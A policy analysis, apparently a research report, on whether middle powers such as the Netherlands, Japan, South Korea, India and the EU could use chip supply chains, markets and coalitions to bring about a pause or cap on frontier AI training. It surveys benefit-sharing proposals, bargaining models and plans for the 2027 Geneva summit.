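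Ozone-depleting gases are also easier to monitor. Scientists can measure them in the atmosphere and compare the results with what governments report. This is how they found that emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, exceed the reported amounts. No comparable measurement reveals a secret training run. In an online discussion of her article on the treaty's lessons for AI, Josephine Schwab says that scientists gave policymakers specific, measurable indicators, and that benchmarks for AI are hard to set because the technology changes quickly.

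### Proposals that join limits to benefits

Most writers on international AI agreements since 2023 have accepted that states behind the frontier would need something in return. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides the options into three groups: sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns. It also discusses a "Grand Bargain" in which states would have to accept safety rules to get access to the benefits, like the American Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s.

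*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a "Frontier AI Collaborative" to give people access to models. Member states would pool money to acquire or build AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves badly. This would be easy to combine with a training cap, since the Collaborative could distribute existing models.

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing centres that must serve developing countries, with development banks paying for access. Gill and Dhar, in *AI will not scale globally without new capacity infrastructure*, add that hardware is useless without agreed rules for sharing it. Their model for sharing is the network of 170 computing centres in 42 countries that processes data from CERN. An engineer in Lagos may now wait days between experiments that one in London can repeat every half hour. Shared centres would help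 her whether or not anyone capped the largest training runs.

The most far-reaching proposal is a joint research centre. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a treaty body that would be the only place allowed to develop the most advanced AI, with a moratorium everywhere else. States that would otherwise have no part in this work would get some influence and a share of the results. But the paper says that staff may have to pass strict tests of expertise and security, so a country with few AI researchers might fund the centre and send almost nobody to work there.

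Some proposals add penalties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of this literature, describes a scheme in which states earn a safety certificate and restrict trade in AI products with states that lack one, much like the ozone treaty's trade measures. Losing that trade would badly hurt a country that imports all its AI, so it might sign under pressure even if it didn't think the terms were fair.

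### Whether the benefits would arrive

Dennis and colleagues raise several doubts about their own proposals. In 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, so poorer states would have good reason to distrust a new promise. A country that planned around shared AI and then lost it could end up more dependent than before, and powerful states could extract concessions by threatening to withdraw it. Sharing the technology itself might speed up a race by giving a state that had been too far behind a chance of winning.

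Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* is more sceptical about the motives behind such offers, which it describes as a form of soft-power rivalry between the United States and China, like foreign aid. Recipients might have to choose a side and still gain little capacity of their own. South Africa, which supports China's plans for AI development and signed the Call for Control, is trying to avoid that choice.

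The benefits are also likely to be small. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* estimates that training a single large language model costs $300 to 400 million, so an AI fund as large as the new ozone fund, $695 million over three years, could pay for about two. If the fund bought access instead, at the $18 a month that Dennis and colleagues calculated for moderate use of a leading model in early 2025, it would cover about a million people for three years. Prices have probably fallen since, but Africa alone has 1.5 billion people.

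Spending more on computing might not help much either. The December e15 column *Nerovnost není chudoba. Proč AI rozvojovému světu pomůže, i když bohatí utečou* reports on simulations by the economists Daniel Björkegren, David Lagakos and Mitchell VanVuren. In half of their scenarios, AI widens the income gap between rich and poor countries by at least 40%. Compute subsidies are extremely inefficient in the simulations, and the gap widens even with transfers of 5% of rich countries' GDP a year. Only a faster spread of knowledge, management methods and technology stops it from widening.

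The economist Tyler Cowen objects that these results come from odd assumptions, such as AI making legal services in Africa much cheaper while doing nothing for farming. He adds that poor countries can become richer even as the gap widens. Both objections seem fair, and they count against the complaint about a cap. If what matters is whether people in poor countries become better off, a permanent gap in the size of training runs is a poor measure of injustice.

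Promises to share AI's benefits would be more believable if the benefits came first and did not depend on one supplier. Governments could release the weights of models already judged safe, or pay into a fund before the cap takes effect. Recipients would have some power if they had an equal vote in running the fund and if their obligations depended on payment, as under the ozone treaty. Tying obligations to payment would be riskier for AI, because a country released from a cap could do more harm than one that kept using CFCs for a few years.

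### Countries that bear the risk without a say

Fairness can also be a reason for a cap. The 2023 paper on MAGIC notes that states shut out of AI development are likely to suffer some of the greatest damage from dangerous systems. They have weaker hospitals, fewer computer security specialists and less money for recovery. Their people did not choose the risk and cannot vote out the politicians who permit it. *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*, a September 2026 opinion article in The Tribune, argued that companies that profit from AI should not alone decide how much risk societies accept.

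If frontier AI succeeds, most countries get only the services, while the United States also gets the companies' profits, the tax revenue and the military advantage. If it fails badly, everyone may suffer. Governments without frontier AI companies should therefore accept less risk for faster progress than Washington does, unless their people gain much more from the services. Some poor countries could argue that their people do, since an AI doctor is worth more where there are few human ones.

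The argument gives countries a claim to a say but leaves open what they would do with it. India or South Korea might use a vote to oppose a cap. Agreements limited to those who build the strongest systems could also leave everyone else without a vote. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes the most credible kind of pause as a slowdown that the few developers able to build frontier systems would verify among themselves.

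A government can hold both views of fairness at once. It could ask for both a cap high enough to leave room for its own plans and a vote on when anyone may raise that cap. Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call offers such a vote.

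## Could these governments bring about a halt?

In June 2026, days after Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, people from several AI policy organisations met at the British High Commission in Ottawa. One adviser told them that if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". According to BetaKit, which agreed not to identify the speakers, the adviser, who wanted middle powers to form a coalition, said Canada lacked the right chips to make such a statement.

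A government that shares this doubt has a reason to keep quiet even if it would welcome a pause. Calling for one could annoy Washington and worry investors without leading anyone to stop training. A government that opposes a pause would vote against it even if its own vote decided the matter. The two would behave differently only if the chances of a pause changed, for example if Washington and Beijing began negotiating a limit. Until then, outsiders cannot tell from a government's silence whether it would welcome a pause or oppose one.

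Governments may also stay silent because each expects the others to. A conditional promise, such as "we will support a cap if these other countries do", would be easier to make than a lone appeal. The search found no government that had made one.

### Chip machines and memory

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on AI chips. The Netherlands could refuse export licences for new machines, but a machine takes a year or more to order, build and install, and factories would keep using the ones they have. Forbidding ASML's engineers to service machines abroad would work faster, probably within months. Japan could take similar steps, because Tokyo Electron supplies the equipment that coats silicon wafers for nearly all of these machines, and Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in the coating.

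Both governments have already restricted such exports to China under American pressure. Using the same controls against the United States would be much riskier. ASML's light sources come from its subsidiary in San Diego, so Washington could withhold a part that every machine needs.

South Korea could act fastest. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked and placed beside the processor. The Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make roughly four-fifths of it, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. A Korean export ban could stop most production of new AI chips within a few months, once buyers had used up their stocks. But semiconductors were about a quarter of South Korea's exports in 2025, and both Korean companies have factories in China that need American permission to import equipment. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle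 Powers Wrong*, accepts that countries with a strong position in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but calls using it "economically suicidal".

Even with a complete embargo on AI chips, outside governments could slow training but not stop it. If no new chips appeared for a year, the world's stock would stay at about 17 million H100-equivalents instead of growing to about 56 million at the recent rate. The United States would keep nearly 13 million of those, in theory enough for 34 simultaneous training runs of 10^27 FLOP.

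Retaliation can come quickly. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, and Beijing blocked exports of the company's chips from China. Within weeks, carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch minister suspended his order in November. Buyers also look for other suppliers. After Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Korean companies found some of them elsewhere and began making more at home.

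SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, raises a different objection, that controls singling out particular states for strategic gain weaken international export control regimes, which rest on shared security reasons and apply to all countries alike. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, governments now often impose such controls alone and even bargain over them in trade deals. A coalition that restricted chips for any country breaking an agreed AI rule would follow the regimes' principles more closely than current practice does, though Washington would probably disagree.

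Middle powers could instead help supply chips in return for access to American frontier AI, a deal discussed by Forethought, a research group. A country that made this deal would have less freedom to use its supplies to demand a halt, and many governments would probably prefer the access.

### Energy, capital and markets

The Gulf states could cut the power to a data centre on their territory within a day, but most of the world's AI chips are elsewhere. They could also refuse to invest more in AI companies, but this would hurt the companies only if other investors did not replace them. Selling the shares they already hold would only change who owns them. Cutting oil and gas exports would harm every importing country but have little effect on American laboratories. Gulf governments rely on the United States for chip licences and military protection, so they would lose more from a dispute with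 it than most other governments would.

A country can close a large market to a company within days. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, and ChatGPT went offline there for four weeks, until the company changed its privacy practices. Brazil's supreme court blocked X in August 2024, and the company complied with the court's orders in a little over five weeks. Neither company had to give up much to comply. When India banned TikTok in 2020, the app lost about 200 million users but kept growing elsewhere.

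The European Union has the strongest legal powers of this kind. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover and to restrict or withdraw a model from the market. In October its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said it stood ready "to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the AI Act, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). A market ban would reduce a developer's income, but the developer could still train the model and use it in its own research, where fears of self-improving AI are greatest.

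The United States has punished governments that regulate its technology companies. In July 2025 Donald Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, citing the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro and Brazilian court orders against American social media companies. India would be especially exposed to similar treatment because it sells much of its IT work to American clients.

### A coalition to prevent superintelligence

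A 2025 proposal would combine these powers. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* comes from people linked to Conjecture and ControlAI, two London organisations that campaign on or study the dangers of AI. They think a middle power's usual choice will be a "Vassal's Wager", which means allying with a superpower and hoping that it respects its allies' sovereignty once it has superintelligence. Their alternative is a binding agreement that doesn't need the superpowers at the start:

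1. Governments agree which kinds of AI research are forbidden and what penalty each would bring. Nothing takes effect until the signatories have at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population.
2. Members then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of their AI services.
3. If a non-member crosses a forbidden line, all members impose the matching penalty together. Penalties rise from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation.
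4. In extreme cases members may treat the research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.
5. As membership grows, staying out becomes more expensive, until one superpower can badly weaken the other by joining.
6. All the important countries accept a shared system of verification.

The last step borrows from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which instead gives the United States and China the leading role.

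Reaching 20% of both GDP and population is difficult. The shares below are rounded from IMF and UN figures for 2025, with GDP at market exchange rates.

| Possible coalition | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Takes effect? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 20 states that launched the Call for Control | 15% | 6% | No |
| The same 20 and India | 19% | 24% | Not quite |
| The same 20, India and Japan | 23% | 25% | Yes |
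| EU, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa | 29% | 29% | Yes |

Without India, the coalition would need many populous African and Asian countries to meet the condition on GDP and population. It could also meet that condition without South Korea or Taiwan, where manufacturers make most of the advanced memory and processors, so the condition does not measure how much a coalition could affect the supply of AI chips.

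The plan depends on the assumption that once AI automates the main steps of AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, until it can dominate everyone else. In a companion paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly determines the outcome between states. If this is right, almost any economic sacrifice is worth making to prevent such dominance. If factories, energy and nuclear weapons still limit what the leader can do, as Forethought's advice to middle powers implies, a long embargo is much harder to justify.

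Leicht credits the coalition plan with honesty about what stopping the superpowers would take, but calls it an impossible sell. He objects that members would have no way out and much to gain by defecting. During an embargo, for example, South Korea would lose its largest export, while a single defecting memory maker could charge almost any price. Washington could also make separate offers to each member. Heavy penalties for leaving might hold the group together, but they would make governments more reluctant to join.

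The self-defence clause could start the war it is meant to prevent. The proposal's defenders would answer that doing nothing is also dangerous. According to the companion paper's summary, reposted by Climateer Investing (2025), a country that sees itself losing the race may attack the leader's AI programme while it still can.

The proposal's weakest point is timing. It acknowledges that economic isolation may not deter a superpower that believes superintelligence is close. A related essay, Persuasion's *Time for a global moratorium on superintelligence*, warns that better algorithms and hardware may within years make the necessary computing too small to monitor. Governments that took two decades to negotiate trade agreements would have to move far faster.

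### What models of bargaining suggest

The search found no 2026 paper that modelled a coalition of middle powers imposing a halt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, models two superpowers that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. It puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15% and measures the harm from a catastrophe, C, relative to a safe victory worth 1.

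A simplified version of their model, which leaves out most of its variables, shows the logic. Suppose two equal states have paused, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, and losing is worth nothing. Staying in the pause is then worth 0.5 to each. A state that broke the pause, and was certain to win unless its AI caused a catastrophe, could expect

0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × C

This falls below 0.5 when C is more than about 2.3. A government would keep to the pause if it thought a catastrophe would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as victory would be good.

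Roussel and colleagues leave out the middle powers because few countries have the necessary computing power and talent. But a coalition could change the calculation by punishing whoever broke the pause. If sanctions took away a tenth of the value of winning, C would need to be only about 1.8. However, a tenth of the value of world supremacy is an enormous penalty, and sanctions probably could not impose it.

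In their full model, a chip embargo could also backfire. When the two states are nearly level and neither fears catastrophe enough, racing is the only stable outcome. American developers depend heavily on Dutch, Japanese and Korean products, while China has spent years learning to manage without the best of them. An embargo on both countries would probably hurt the United States more, and narrowing its lead could make both sides race harder.

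*GPS-Bench* (2026) includes a simulation of the dispute over Washington's 2022 chip controls. Its 13 actors, including governments, chipmakers and AI laboratories, behave according to their documented records. They formed 77 coalitions, none with both American and Chinese members. The EU, India and the states that make chipmaking machines all joined the Western group. This is weak evidence about a halt, because the actors were bargaining over export controls and their records predate this year's incidents, but it fits how the Netherlands and Japan have used their controls so far.

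### Market access in return for safety tests

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose a milder use of collective power in an October 2026 commentary for Project Syndicate, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members would let AI companies into their combined markets only if the companies met agreed safety requirements, including testing before deployment and independent audits. The governments would also pool money for safety institutes, share testing facilities and set up a common system for reporting incidents.

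These six partners have about 29% of the world's GDP, as the table shows, and a company would find it much harder to leave all of them than to leave one. The demand is also modest, since Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have already promised in the Paris Call to support independent evaluation where appropriate. It could even produce a conditional stop on sales, if a model that failed its tests stayed off the market in all six.

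LaForge and Orr's plan would not halt training, because its tests come before deployment. Governments could go further and refuse entry to any company that trained a model above a compute cap, but the plan, as summarised, does not include this. A developer facing such a ban would weigh the lost sales abroad, which help pay for its next model, against the value of staying ahead.

Leicht doubts that even testing rules would survive once they became a burden. He argues that a developer can ask the American government for help, and that laws of this kind work best when few politicians are paying attention, but AI now has the attention of presidents. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends a modest collective effort that avoids confronting either superpower, which would rule out most of the coalition plan but perhaps not shared testing.

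The six partners would also have to agree among themselves. Japan's AI law has no penalties, South Korea wants its own frontier model, and India had not published its consultation paper by early December. None of them has adopted the plan.

### Refusals in Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected the September appeals to slow down, and at the UN he rejected international control of AI. On 13 October his national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told a conference in Singapore that countries could not leave cybersecurity to international bodies and "slow-moving" global rules. The Straits Times reported his remarks in *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*, which also mentions that Singapore's foreign minister had proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety in September.

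Money is one reason for the American position. AI investment may reach 2.5% of American GDP next year, according to a projection cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, so holding back a few companies could affect the whole economy. Fear of China is another reason. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that some people even treat the danger of uncontrolled AI as an argument for racing.

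Washington does accept some controls of its own. In June Trump cancelled an executive order on testing frontier models before release because he thought it too burdensome, then signed it with one change, the blogger Zvi recounts in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. An order against Anthropic the same month showed that the United States can stop a company from serving its best models.

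American policy could also change without Trump. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin reports that the Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, short of the 290 and 67 needed to override a veto. He suggests that both parties might still support requiring companies to secure their models against theft before they train more powerful ones, which would be a conditional halt. Such a law would do more than any action by a middle power.

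China's refusal is less well documented, and its reasons are unclear because the search did not cover Chinese official statements. China does discuss AI with the United States. After Xi Jinping's visit in September, the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. The Korea Times reports that earlier talks between the US Treasury and Chinese economic planners covered financial stability and misuse of AI by criminals and others.

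Only the United States and China are taking part in these talks, although any agreement would affect everyone. The political scientist Ian Bremmer (2026) warns that if middle powers do nothing, the two powers will lock developing countries into bilateral arrangements on infrastructure, digital systems and security. Exclusion does not always hurt a country that wants a halt, because a cap agreed by Washington and Beijing would restrain nearly all frontier development without anyone else's signature. However, those two governments would also decide alone when to lift it.

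### How allies have responded to pressure

American pressure has changed allies' technology policies. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Ottawa dropped the tax two days later. After lobbying from Washington, the Netherlands kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China. These cases concern a tax and an export licence, but a government planning to restrict American AI companies would have to expect at least as much pressure.

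This pressure may have stopped some allies from supporting a pause, but this is an inference, since no minister in the statements found has said so. Britain is the most suggestive case. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said cooperation on AI security with countries such as France, Germany and Canada should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes Britain as "noticeably absent" from the Call for Control in September. Yet Britain joined the Paris Call in November, after Prime Minister Andy Burnham had promised to lead on a global agreement.

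Britain may have avoided the Call because its text asked for a new international institution, which Trump opposes. Britain may equally have disliked the text for other reasons or received it late. Canada, which depends on American trade far more than Britain does, signed both declarations, so pressure from Washington alone does not determine whether a government signs.

Even without a threat, allies also have to consider their access to frontier models. Chatham House describes a strategy in which a country commits fully to one superpower in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs, and gives up pooling its influence with others. According to Leicht's *Locked Down*, officials in Washington have been restricting the most capable models to trusted partners. A government that wants to be a trusted partner has a reason not to lead a campaign for a halt. After June's order, though,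 nobody can be sure of access.

### The Geneva summit of June 2027

The next global AI summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, back to back with the UN's AI for Good meeting, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. Switzerland's two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* gives the motto, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and a budget of about 6 million francs. Fabiola Gianotti, former head of CERN, is in charge of carrying out the plans. The Swiss also want to discuss how developing countries can take part in AI, as Swissinfo's *Le sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* reports.

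None of these published plans mentions a pause, a compute cap or a capability threshold. The government chose the two priorities in July, before the debate about pacing began in earnest, so the agenda may still change. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to arrive with a common safety programme and clear red lines for frontier development.

Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the Swiss parliament, makes a similar request in a late November column for Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt*. He wants the summit to create an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, like those that already exist for nuclear energy, large banks and chemical and biological hazards. Geneva would have a role in AI like Basel's in banking, where central banks and regulators negotiate standards that each country then writes into its own law. Members of every party group in parliament have backed a motion for more ambition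 and money, and the government, after some hesitation, has recommended accepting it.

Standards on the Basel model could include a limit on training, but each government would have to enforce it. The summit could sooner influence governments that keep quiet because they expect to be alone. Switzerland could ask every delegation whether it would support a cap if a stated number of others did too. The answers would distinguish governments that doubt a halt is possible from those that do not want one. A country that said yes would not be committed until enough others had also said yes.

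Any talks that continue after Geneva will move to a less sympathetic host, the United Arab Emirates. The country will hold the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Emirati AI minister has said that it will not slow down on AI.
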